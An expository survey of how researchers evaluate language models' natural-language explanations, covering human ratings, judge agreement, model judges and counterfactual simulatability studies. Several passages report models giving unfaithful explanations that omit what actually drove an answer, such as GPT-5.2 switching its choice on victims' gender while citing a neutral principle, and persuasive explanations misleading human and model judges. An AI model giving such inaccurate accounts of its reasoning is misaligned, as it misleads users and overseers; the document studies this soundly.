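To find out what people value in an explanation, Wiegreffe and colleagues calculated each score's Spearman rank correlation with acceptability. This correlation is 1 if two scores put the explanations in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.31 for grammar, 0.25 for generality, 0.22 for support for the label, 0.17 for factuality, 0.16 for the amount of information and 0.05 for new information.

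No single quality comes close to determining whether people accept an explanation. This list doesn't show that people care more about grammar than about reasons, because the calculation pools GPT-3's explanations with those from the three human datasets. GPT-3 made almost no grammatical errors, so grammar can't explain why judges accepted some of its explanations and rejected others. The correlation between grammar and acceptance must come mostly from the human-written explanations, especially those in CoS-E, which were often ungrammatical and which judges almost always rejected.

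The pooling may also hide the value of new information. ECQA's explanations added the most new information, but judges accepted only slightly more than half of them, perhaps because of how the study presented them. Disagreement between judges also lowers all the correlations, since the acceptability judgments came from a separate round and not necessarily from the same people.

### A simpler question and a larger gap

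Marasović and colleagues had three judges answer a single question about each explanation: "Does the explanation justify the answer?" The judges could choose yes, weak yes, weak no or no, which counted as 100, 67, 33 and 0. The researchers call the average an explanation's plausibility. GPT-3's explanations scored 50.6 across four tasks, and human-written explanations scored 76.3.

| Task | GPT-3 | Human-written |
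|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| ECQA | 45.1 | 70.9 |
| Picking the more nonsensical sentence | 42.2 | 77.2 |
| Deciding whether a post is offensive | 72.7 | 79.8 |

The last task raises GPT-3's average considerably. The reference explanation for every inoffensive post was that it "does not imply anything offensive". GPT-3 learned to write this and scored 92.7 on such posts. It scored 52.6 on offensive posts, which require an actual reason. If only the offensive posts are counted in that task, GPT-3's average over the four tasks is about 46.

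Scores also varied between labels. On e-SNLI, GPT-3 scored 66.0 for neutral pairs, 43.8 for contradictions and 27.1 for entailments. People also found entailment hardest to explain, scoring 63.5 against 87.9 for neutral pairs. When a hypothesis obviously follows from its premise, it is hard to explain why without repeating one of them.

These results look worse for GPT-3 than those of Wiegreffe and colleagues, but the studies used different methods. Marasović and colleagues used explanations from the datasets in their prompts and had judges rate the human explanation alongside the model's as a reference point. They also let the model choose its own labels and evaluated only the cases it got right. Excluding the wrong answers should have helped GPT-3, if anything.

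*CaT-BENCH* (2024), a test of whether models understand which steps of a plan depend on others, shows how much the choice of cases matters. Crowdworkers rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that an answer contained all the relevant details. GPT-4o's explanations averaged 3.84, but only 2.93 when the researchers gave a zero to every explanation of a wrong answer. Neither number is the true quality of the explanations. A good explanation of a wrong answer misleads the reader if it justifies the answer, but it could be very useful if it accurately showed where the model went wrong.

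### Choosing the best of five

Wiegreffe and colleagues had GPT-3 write five explanations for each case, one by choosing the most probable token at each step and four by sampling at random from the model's probabilities. All three judges accepted the first explanation in 46.3% of CommonsenseQA cases and 31.5% of SNLI cases. They accepted the sampled explanations less often, at average rates of 25.1% and 11.3%. But at least one of the five satisfied all three judges in 79.5% of CommonsenseQA cases and 51.2% of SNLI cases. If an explanation needed to satisfy only two judges, the shares rose to 97.7% and 79.5%.

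Making five attempts would produce much of this gain even if GPT-3 were not especially good at explaining the case in question. If each attempt succeeded independently at the rates above, at least one of the five would satisfy every judge in about 83% of CommonsenseQA cases and 58% of SNLI cases. Inconsistent judges will also approve some explanations unanimously by chance, which is more likely to happen at least once in five attempts than in one.

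Wiegreffe and colleagues trained T0-3B, a model with three billion weights, as a filter to choose one explanation for the user. For each task they collected about 19,000 human judgments, including those for testing. Judges saw five explanations of the same answer and marked all the acceptable ones. The filter learned to predict these judgments from the question, the gold label and the explanation, and then picked the explanation it rated most likely to be acceptable. The researchers also trained a version that received only the explanation.

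The table shows how often all three judges had accepted the chosen explanation. The last column uses verdicts from new judges, to check that the filter had not just learned the preferences of particular judges.

| How the explanation was chosen | CommonsenseQA | SNLI | SNLI, new judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.6% | 14.7% | 13.6% |
| Most probable according to GPT-3 | 52.0% | 32.0% | 31.6% |
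| Filter given only the explanation | 47.3% | 30.9% | 27.8% |
| Full filter | 59.9% | 38.7% | 35.0% |
| Best possible choice | 82.0% | 52.4% | 46.4% |

The full filter outperformed GPT-3's own probabilities by about 8 points on CommonsenseQA and 7 on SNLI, roughly a quarter to a third of the possible improvement. The best possible results are slightly higher than the shares given in the paper's text. The filter still worked reasonably well with new judges.

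No one can tell whether a sentence supports an answer without knowing the answer, so I would expect the filter given only the explanation to do worse than it did if it were measuring support.

 

Yet it achieved well over half of the full filter's improvement over a random choice. Much of what makes people accept an explanation is evidently visible in the sentence itself.

The full filter selected for content as well as style, however. In the 156 CommonsenseQA cases where it rejected GPT-3's most probable explanation, its choices scored higher than the explanations they replaced, both for support (0.9 against 0.5) and for new information (0.7 against 0.1). In the 91 such SNLI cases, support rose from −0.2 to 0.5. Grammar scores fell slightly on both tasks. The filter thus learned to prefer more informative explanations from simple judgments of whether an explanation was acceptable. This is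 further reason to doubt that new information hardly matters to people.

With filtering, judges preferred GPT-3's explanations to those in ECQA in 70.1% of comparisons, up from 45.7%. Against e-SNLI's explanations, the rate rose only slightly, from 40.7% to 43.2%.

### Good explanations of answers the model would not give

GPT-3 would have chosen the gold label itself in only about half of these cases. Wiegreffe and colleagues divided the ratings accordingly.

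| Score | CommonsenseQA, GPT-3 chose the gold label | CommonsenseQA, GPT-3 chose another | SNLI, GPT-3 chose the gold label | SNLI, GPT-3 chose another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Factuality | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Grammar | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| New information | 0.0 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Support for the label | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Amount of information | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
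| Acceptability | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

On CommonsenseQA, people accepted the explanations equally often in both groups. On SNLI, they slightly preferred explanations of labels that GPT-3 would not have chosen.

The only sizeable difference in GPT-3's favour is in support on CommonsenseQA, at 0.7 against 0.3. But judges skipped the support question when they found no new information, and they found new information less often when GPT-3 would have chosen the gold label. When this is taken into account, the explanation added something relevant in about 43% of judgements in one group and 42% in the other.

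People's ratings of explanations can show little about the model, because accepting an explanation is no evidence of how the model chooses its answers. Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded that GPT-3's explanations were not faithful enough for real use. Chen and colleagues later found that an explanation's plausibility was also a poor guide to whether it lets people predict the model's other answers.

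Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that the usual ways of getting an answer from a language model are imperfect, and that GPT-3 may have encoded facts supporting the gold label even when it chose another. Its explanation could then reflect those facts, which would count in the explanation's favour, but the explanation would still not be the reason for the model's answer.

Gold labels are also the easiest answers to defend, since good reasons for them usually exist. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) asked four Llama and Qwen models to explain every label they reasonably could for 500 inference pairs, and allowed them to decline if a label was indefensible. Three of the models explained all three labels for practically every pair, and the fourth explained 2.87 on average. Four human experts, who wrote explanations only for labels they considered right, together covered an average of 1.76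 labels per pair. Some pairs are ambiguous, but the models explained far more labels than human disagreement would account for.

### The options that judges could not see

Wiegreffe and colleagues hid the wrong answers to CommonsenseQA questions from the judges, so that judges who preferred another answer could more easily pretend the gold label was right.

Hiding the other answer options from judges removes one bias but weakens the test of support. Suppose a model explains that a frisbee in play is likely to be in the "air" because people throw frisbees to each other. A judge who sees only "air" may well accept this, but one who also sees "park" and "outside" might notice that the explanation fits them too. Hiding the options also put ECQA at a disadvantage, as the researchers acknowledge, and judges often complained that its explanations contained too much information.

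SNLI always uses the same set of labels, but a judge who has been told the right one may still overlook a mismatch between it and the explanation. In one case, the premise describes a uniformed officer standing beside a large structure, the hypothesis says that an officer is enjoying coffee in a shop, and the correct label is "contradiction". GPT-3's most probable explanation was that the officer is "not necessarily" one enjoying coffee in a shop, which supports "neutral" instead.

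For *ACORN*, Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) collected ratings on eight criteria from five judges for each of 3,500 explanations, some written by people and some by GPT-3.5. The judges saw the possible answers and said which one, if any, the explanation justified. The researchers could then compare this with the answer the explanation was supposed to support. They reasonably treat a mismatch as a sign of unfaithfulness, but a match doesn't show that an explanation is faithful.

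Zuo and colleagues found a similar effect of context when models did the judging. Each model scored, from 0 to 1, how well its own explanations justified their labels. Llama-70B's average score was 0.85 when it saw one explanation at a time and 0.65 when it saw all its explanations for the pair together. Llama-8B's average fell from 0.80 to 0.50.

An explanation can also change how plausible people find an answer. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue for and against answers to 50 CommonsenseQA questions and 50 questions about social situations. Five people rated the plausibility of each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). On CommonsenseQA, an argument for a wrong option raised its average rating from 2.41 to 2.86, and an argument against the answer marked correct lowered its rating by more than a point.

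Even arguments in favour of the gold label lowered its rating, from 4.35 to 3.91. Palta and colleagues suggest that people expect speakers not to state the obvious, so defending an obvious answer makes them doubt it. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, which makes the comparison less reliable, but a difference between studies would not easily explain the contrast between right and wrong options.

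These results complicate the use of gold labels as a control. Wiegreffe and colleagues worried that people's opinion of an answer would affect their rating of the explanation. The explanation also seems to affect their opinion of the answer, so when judges say that an explanation supports an answer, they may partly be reporting that the explanation persuaded them.

### Who judges, and how far they agree

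Wiegreffe and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement observed between judges, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if their ratings were assigned at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Across all seven scores, alpha was 0.38 for GPT-3's CommonsenseQA explanations and 0.40 for its SNLI explanations. For support alone, it was 0.45 on CommonsenseQA and only 0.04 on SNLI. About 45% of the judges' answers about support on SNLI were yes, but the judges agreed on which explanations deserved a yes barely more than expected by chance. The average therefore gives some indication of how readily these judges said yes, but very little of which explanations supported their labels.

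Alpha can be low even when people agree. For grammar on CommonsenseQA it was −0.01, because judges called nearly everything grammatical and random assignment would have produced just as much agreement. This doesn't explain the low alpha for support on SNLI, where yes and no answers were almost equally common.

Agreement was low despite efforts to raise it. The researchers revised their questions three or four times and replaced the work of judges whose removal substantially improved alpha. Candidates also had to pass an 18-question exam. The first 17 candidates matched the researchers' answers on 5 to 14 questions, with a median of 11, which became the pass mark.

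Twelve people judged GPT-3's SNLI explanations. Half of them each completed 14 or fewer of the 750 assignments, so the other six must have completed nearly nine-tenths. All judges lived in one of five mainly English-speaking countries, and Wiegreffe and colleagues warn that other groups might judge differently.

Marasović and colleagues had similar trouble. Their judges had to choose the correct label before rating an explanation, to show that they understood the case. The researchers dropped this step for ECQA because they couldn't teach crowdworkers well enough to pick the best of several likely answers. The judges' agreement on GPT-3's explanations for ECQA was 0.12 by Fleiss' kappa, another measure that corrects for chance.

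Some disagreement about whether an explanation is plausible is legitimate. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026) argue that plausibility depends on the reader's expertise, since technical terms may impress a layperson while a doctor sees that the reasoning is wrong. They also object to treating one human explanation as the standard, because people can have different good reasons for the same decision.

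One way to deal with this is to specify whose view counts. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), models tried to explain inference labels as particular annotators would, and two trained judges decided whether each explanation made sense for that annotator. The judges agreed on 82.8% of 600 decisions. One judge approved 27.0% of the explanations from a model that had only been prompted, and 45.5% of those from the best of the trained models. At such rates, chance agreement would probably be a little over 50%, so the judges did much better than chance on a question that sounds harder.

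### Ratings of newer models

Newer models get better ratings, but the questionnaires differ, so it is hard to measure the progress. In *From Data to Commonsense Reasoning* (2024), people rated GPT-3.5's explanations of 20 questions, and 66% of the ratings were "good" or "excellent". The paper recommends that explanations also say why the other options are wrong, as the explanations in ECQA do.

Some recent questionnaires are less precise than the one from 2021. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), participants rated e-SNLI explanations from 1 to 5 for "coherence" and "trustworthiness", which meant that people could rely on the explanation. A reader can check whether an explanation fits the two short sentences in an e-SNLI example, but can't tell from the text alone whether it reliably describes how the model made its decision.

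Measuring what people do with explanations, as well as how they rate them, is more informative than ratings alone. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI. They got 48.5% right when they saw only the AI's answer, 55.5% when they also saw an expert's explanation, and 72.5% when they also saw a language model's explanation. They also rated the model's explanations most favourably, so the preference for model-written explanations can reflect a real benefit. Even so, participants failed to correct more than half of the AI's wrong answers.

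In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who found a model's reasoning, or a summary of it, helpful usually believed the answer was correct. The more convincing the explanations were, the worse people were at spotting wrong answers.

### Models in place of human judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use models to judge explanations. Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, turned support for the label into a formula:

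consistency = P(gold label | question, explanation) − P(gold label | question)

The two probabilities come from two models, one trained to answer with the explanation and one without it. A positive score means the explanation makes the gold label more likely. The researchers used this score, along with automatic scores for plausibility and variety of wording, to train a small model to write better explanations. Human judges preferred only the new model's explanations in 67% to 83% of cases, depending on the dataset.

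People preferred the new explanations most strongly on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, but the average consistency score there rose only from −0.02 to at most 0.04. The score hardly captured what people liked about the explanations. Wording typical of the label can also raise it.

Brassard and colleagues gave four large chat models the same questionnaire and instructions they had given people. GPT-4o did best overall, with an average correlation of 0.72 with the human majority. The models seem better at judging which answer an explanation supports, where the best correlation was 0.84, than at judging whether it contains unnecessary information, where the best was 0.54.

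However, a model was less useful than another person as an extra judge. Two people plus a model reached a correlation of 0.83 with the majority of all five human judges, while three people reached 0.89. The three people had an advantage because they were among the five, but adding a model to three people did not help either. Brassard and colleagues advise against replacing human judges completely.

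Model judges also tend to be lenient. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compared three of them with 12 people on 24 explanations of software failures. The models mostly agreed with people about whether an explanation identified the cause and suggested what to do. But they passed about 90% of the explanations on brevity, while people passed 58%. The models also agreed with one another much more than the people did, so agreement among model judges is not a sign that people would agree with them.

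In annotation generally, models seem to agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 studies with several models. On the tasks where people agreed more, their average agreement (alpha) was 0.61, and nearly all the models scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other tasks, people's alpha was 0.28 and the models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. If this holds for explanations, a model can serve as an additional crowdworker, but it can't settle questions that divide crowdworkers.

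Arguments also sway models' judgments. Palta and colleagues gave their arguments to 17 models, and arguments for wrong CommonsenseQA options raised the models' ratings by about one point out of five, twice as much as they raised people's. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that judge answers to questions about images. The researchers kept the answers the same and varied only the explanations. Plausible explanations misled the judges, though the size of the effect differed between models and datasets.

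## Whether an explanation lets people predict the model's other answers

If readers use an explanation to predict how the model will answer a related question, researchers can check the prediction by asking the model that question. They cannot check a rating against the model's later answers, because a rating records only what people think of the explanation.

Chen and colleagues built a test on this idea in 2023. In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered yes to the question "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?" It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca too, but when asked whether it is, GPT-4 answered no. The explanation was coherent and its facts were right, but it would lead readers to predict the second answer incorrectly.

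### The test step by step

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions take several steps of factual reasoning, and on a set of online posts with two replies each, where the model picks the reply that people preferred. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer, either in a chain of thought or post hoc.
2. Language models read the explanation and write related questions, ten per explanation for StrategyQA and six for the preference task.
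3. Judges read the original question, the answer and the explanation, and infer what the model would answer to each related question. If they can't infer an answer, the researchers drop the question.
4. The model answers the remaining questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the inferred ones.

The researchers wanted questions whose answers a reader could infer from the explanation, but judges could infer the answers to only 59% of the questions written for StrategyQA. The scores cover only that 59%.

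Call the remaining set C\*. For a question x′ in this set, h(x′) is the answer people infer and o(x′) is the model's actual answer. Simulation precision is the share of matches:

precision = (1 / |C\*|) · Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)]

The square bracket contributes 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The formula for simulation generality is:

generality = 1 − average of α(x′, x″) over all pairs of questions in C\*

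Chen and colleagues used three measures of similarity for α. The simplest is the number of words that two questions share divided by the number of distinct words across both, ignoring words such as "a" and "in".

Suppose a model says that a steel spoon would sink in a bath, because anything made of steel sinks in water. Four related questions might turn out like this:

| Related question | Inferred answer | Model's answer |
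|---|---|---|
| Would a steel key sink in a pond? | yes | yes |
| Would a steel bolt sink in a pond? | yes | yes |
| Would a steel ship sink in a harbour? | yes | no |
| Would a wooden spoon sink in a pond? | can't tell | – |

The wooden spoon question doesn't count, and two of the other three answers match, so precision is 0.67. The key and bolt questions share three of their five words ("steel", "sink" and "pond"), so their similarity is 0.6. Each shares two of six words with the ship question, which gives 0.33. The average similarity across the three pairs is 0.42, and generality is one minus that average, or 0.58.

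If the ship question had been about a steel nail in a pond, and the model had said yes, precision would have been 1 and generality 0.4, even with the same model and explanation. Both scores depend heavily on who writes the questions, and Chen and colleagues advise users and developers to choose the kind of question that matters for their purposes.

### Whose knowledge the judges should use

Judges did not always agree on what they could infer from an explanation. When asked whether a monkey would outlive a human on average, a model answered no, because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some judges thought they could infer from this how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since it evidently compares lifespans. Others thought they couldn't, since the explanation gives no lifespan for either animal.

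Chen and colleagues therefore asked judges to decide whether the question, answer and explanation together logically entailed an answer to the new question. This leaves less room for guesses based on a general impression of the model.

Judges could still use common sense. "Omnivores can use chopsticks" entails that pigs can use chopsticks, because pigs are omnivores, while "Omnivores can eat meat" entails nothing about chopsticks. But a model that did not count pigs as omnivores could say that pigs can't use chopsticks without contradicting its explanation. Finding out what the model believed for every question would take too long, so the researchers told judges to follow the explanation wherever it applied and fill any gaps with human knowledge.

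Testing explanations on people who don't know what the model believes is sensible if the aim is to find out whether explanations help their readers, who don't know either. But these people can make wrong predictions because their knowledge differs from the model's, even if the explanation is faithful.

Agreement between judges was limited, even with these rules and an exam they had to pass first. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.50 on StrategyQA and 0.27 on the preference task. Agreement between GPT-4 and people was about the same (0.49 and 0.30), so the researchers used GPT-4 to judge the preference task and kept human judges for StrategyQA.

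### How precise the explanations were

| Task | GPT-3.5, chain of thought | GPT-3.5, post-hoc | GPT-4, chain of thought | GPT-4, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Preferences | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

On StrategyQA, precision averaged about 80%, so about one in five inferences was wrong, compared with half for random guessing. Precision was higher on the preference task, although the models were less accurate there. Generality and precision were unrelated on both tasks, so explanations that applied to more varied questions did not lead to more or less accurate inferences.

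The table shows no clear difference in precision between chains of thought and post-hoc explanations, although Chen and colleagues had expected chains of thought to be more precise. Even an explanation written after the answer can describe a rule that the model tends to follow.

To check that the test could detect bad explanations, the researchers took StrategyQA questions that the model had answered correctly and made it justify the opposite answer. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so readers given the forced explanations predicted the model's other answers wrongly more often than correctly. This would be expected if the model's answers to related questions stayed consistent with its original answers.

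This control was fairly easy to pass, because an explanation that defends a wrong answer usually has to include something false or irrelevant. The control doesn't show how well the test detects explanations that give a true and relevant reason the model didn't use, which are harder to catch.

Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between people's plausibility ratings of the explanations and the explanations' precision. When they compared four explanations for each question, the average rank correlation was 0.02. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.38, so the ratings were not pure noise. The precision scores were also noisy because each was based on about six questions. This would have weakened any correlation, but a strong link would probably still have been visible. The researchers concluded that training models to write explanations people like may not make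 their behaviour easier to predict.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret because nobody measured how well people predict without an explanation. The models answered about 76% of the original StrategyQA questions correctly. If the related questions were about as hard, a reader who ignored the explanation and always predicted that the model would answer correctly would have done nearly as well as the judges. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) use such predictions to train models. To discourage this shortcut, they warn the predictor that the model makes mistakes and that predicting the correct answer will not work.

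### Predicting with and without the explanation

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, made the missing comparison between predictions with and without an explanation. They showed 28 volunteers, mostly frequent users of language models, a StrategyQA question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. The volunteers predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without its explanation and then with it.

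Three language models wrote some of the follow-ups. The researchers produced the rest by altering the original question. They might change a quantity ("Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?"), replace a key term with a related one, add relevant facts, or change a background assumption, for instance by asking what would happen if France had a president instead of a king.

| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
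|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Changed assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Added facts | 76% | 82% |
| Related term | 76% | 80% |
| Changed quantity | 82% | 84% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Explanations raised accuracy by only two percentage points. Each type had 100 questions, so even the largest gain was just six more correct predictions. Yet the volunteers' average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

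The volunteers' written reasons help explain this. Volunteers did well when the explanation stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up, and badly when it contained a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. One volunteer noted that the explanation compared mail carriers to more dangerous jobs, and took this to mean that the model would call police officers' work dangerous.

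Hong and Roth also had two models make the predictions, and the models appeared to benefit far more. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for the weaker model, GPT-3.5, and by about 15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 had less to gain because it predicted better without explanations. On questions with added facts, for example, it was right 63% of the time before seeing any explanation, compared with 41% for GPT-3.5.

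Which type of question gave the largest gain also depended on the judge. Replacing a key term gave the largest gain for the weaker judge in four of six comparisons, while changing a quantity gave one of the largest gains for the stronger judge. A study with only one type of question and one judge could therefore show a large benefit or almost none.

The models' gains are not comparable with people's, because the models could decline to guess and Hong and Roth counted this as a wrong answer. When GPT-4 wrote both the chains of thought and the follow-up questions, the weaker judge attempted 91% of the questions with the explanation and 57% without it, and its overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84% to 88%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%, roughly half the reported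 gain. The same adjustment halves the stronger judge's gain on these questions, from about 15 points to 7.

Some benefit remains, since the judge was usually right about the extra questions it attempted, but people did not get that benefit. When model judges and people answered the same questions, their yes-or-no predictions matched only about 60% of the time, so success with a model judge is weak evidence that an explanation would help a human reader.

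### Explanations of longer answers

A yes-or-no answer either matches a prediction or doesn't, but nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, dealt with this by dividing explanations into small pieces of information. If an explanation says that a summary should include the key event and any quotations, it has two such pieces. A new article is a fair test if it contains both. Precision is then the share of the pieces that appear in the model's summary of the new article:

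precision = pieces of the explanation found in the output / all pieces of the explanation

For medical advice, the researchers separated the patient's details from the suggestions, then checked the new patient's question for the details and the model's reply for the suggestions.

| Task and explanation | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries, chain of thought | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries, post-hoc | 0.49 | 0.89 |
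| Medical advice, chain of thought | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical advice, post-hoc | 0.26 | 0.59 |

These are human judgements of explanations from GPT-4 Turbo. The difference in generality is partly due to the prompts, which asked for abstract explanations of summaries and detailed explanations of medical advice. The high precision for summaries may not mean much either, because almost any competent summary includes the key event. A reader could predict this without an explanation, and the study did not test how well people predict without one.

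The low precision for medical advice is just as hard to interpret. GPT-4 Turbo also divided up the explanations, and it did so correctly for 96% of the summary explanations but only 57% of the medical ones. As a check, Limpijankit and colleagues had the model write its answers with the original explanation in view, and precision was 1.00. They inferred that the low scores came from the model's failure to follow its explanations, not from the method.

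But following the old explanation would sometimes be a mistake. In one of the paper's examples, a user has chest pain during exercise, and the model might suggest exercising less intensely. If the user adds that they recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might instead suggest stopping the supplement. The new question counts as a fair test because it keeps all the original details, so the model loses points for reacting to the new information, even though its first explanation could have been perfectly faithful.

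### The case that explanations do help

The strongest positive evidence comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), in which Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most cases were short descriptions of people, built from data tables. For example, the model might read a patient's age, blood pressure and symptoms and say whether the patient had heart disease. The second case in each pair usually came from the same table, which kept it realistic, and differed from the first in at most two features.

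Five other models predicted the answers with and without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues then calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanations had achieved:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

GPT-5.2's explanations raised prediction accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, a normalized gain (the share of errors removed) of about 35%. Every model's explanations helped on average, with normalized gains from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for a small Gemma 3 model. Beyond a modest size, larger models did not reliably produce more helpful explanations.

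The gain varied widely between tasks. It was 43% for predicting diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. On those dilemmas, some models' explanations made predictions worse. Overall, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

An explanation can improve predictions without revealing anything specific to the model that wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

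| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations consistently helped more than those borrowed from other models, and Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. The advantage was small, since borrowed explanations provided about 90% of the benefit. Different models may decide for similar reasons, which could make borrowed explanations roughly accurate too. But much of the gain could come from general information about the task, or from correcting a habit of the predictors. Without an explanation, they often expected the answer to change when it didn't, and explanations cut these errors by a third to a half. The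 two strongest predictors gained only about 5 percentage points in accuracy, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) found a similar pattern in questions about short passages of text. Chains of thought from three small models raised a predictor's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while post-hoc explanations raised it by only 3 to 4. But chains from one model, Llama-3-8B, raised accuracy by 24 points for its own answers and by an average of 18 points for other models' answers. In one case, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the chain of thought already included the fact that the passage didn't mention such an office. That fact would help predict the answers of any model that reads the passage carefully.

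The benefit disappeared when researchers looked at odd behaviour in ordinary use. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent search models' replies for unexpected behaviour, then edit the prompts to find the cause. Most of the replies were to real users' prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

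Karvonen and colleagues asked two Qwen models to explain their own unexpected behaviour and gave the explanations to five predictors, which predicted whether particular edits would change that behaviour. The explanations didn't help any of the predictors. The researchers suggest that their result may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks differ. A description of a patient has only a handful of features, so an explanation can include the ones that matter, but almost any word in an open-ended prompt could be the cause. A model that misreads "max" and "min" may not mention them in its explanation.

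They also found no sign that a model has privileged knowledge of its own behaviour. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour and another to predict the first model's behaviour from the same data, and the two did equally well.

### What a failed prediction shows

When a reader follows an explanation and predicts the wrong answer, the explanation may be unfaithful, but there are other possibilities.

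An explanation may fail to predict a model's answers because the model is inconsistent. If it answers yes to a question 70% of the time, no explanation can help a reader predict its answer correctly more than 70% of the time. Mayne and colleagues measured this limit by asking two models the same questions many times and calculating how well a predictor would do if it always chose the most likely answer. The highest possible gain was 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, while the explanations achieved about 35% for both. Inconsistency therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from 100% and a seventh of Gemma's.

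Inconsistency in a model's answers doesn't entirely excuse an explanation that fails to predict them, because a faithful explanation of a close decision would make clear that it was close. Mayne and colleagues never saw an explanation that did this.

The reader and the model may also disagree about facts. Chen and colleagues describe a model that says a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. To predict whether it will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader has to know what it believes a dollar bill weighs. A wrong prediction here wouldn't show that the model had failed to compare weights. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing follow-ups that need no new facts or by asking the model for its belief directly.

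For the Casablanca example, researchers could ask GPT-4 the pork belly question twenty times, and also ask whether pork belly is pork. If nearly all its answers were that pork belly is easy to find and that it is pork, neither inconsistent answers nor a knowledge gap would explain the wrong prediction, and GPT-4 would not be applying the rule its explanation suggested.

Even a failed prediction wouldn't prove that the explanation was wrong about the BLT. A model can base one answer on religion and diet, and the next on restaurant reviews from its training data. An explanation that cites religion and diet would then be faithful to the first answer but useless for predicting the second. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped less as the follow-up cases became more different from the original, as one would expect if some explanations apply only to the original answer. A failed prediction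 is better evidence of unfaithfulness when the two questions are nearly the same and the stated reason clearly covers both.

One of their moral dilemmas comes close to this. GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved and killed the men. A reader needs no further facts to apply the principle, which gives the same answer in both versions. Since the study recorded only one answer to each version, the switch could be chance. If it persisted over repeated trials, the victims' gender, which the explanation did not mention, would be affecting the decision.

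## Whether an explanation mentions what changed the answer

When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women in a moral dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer changed, although its explanation had not mentioned gender. Other researchers test for such omissions by adding something to a question, seeing whether the model's answer changes, and checking whether the explanation mentions the addition. Nobody has to predict the model's answer, so a reader's own beliefs about the subject no longer affect the score.

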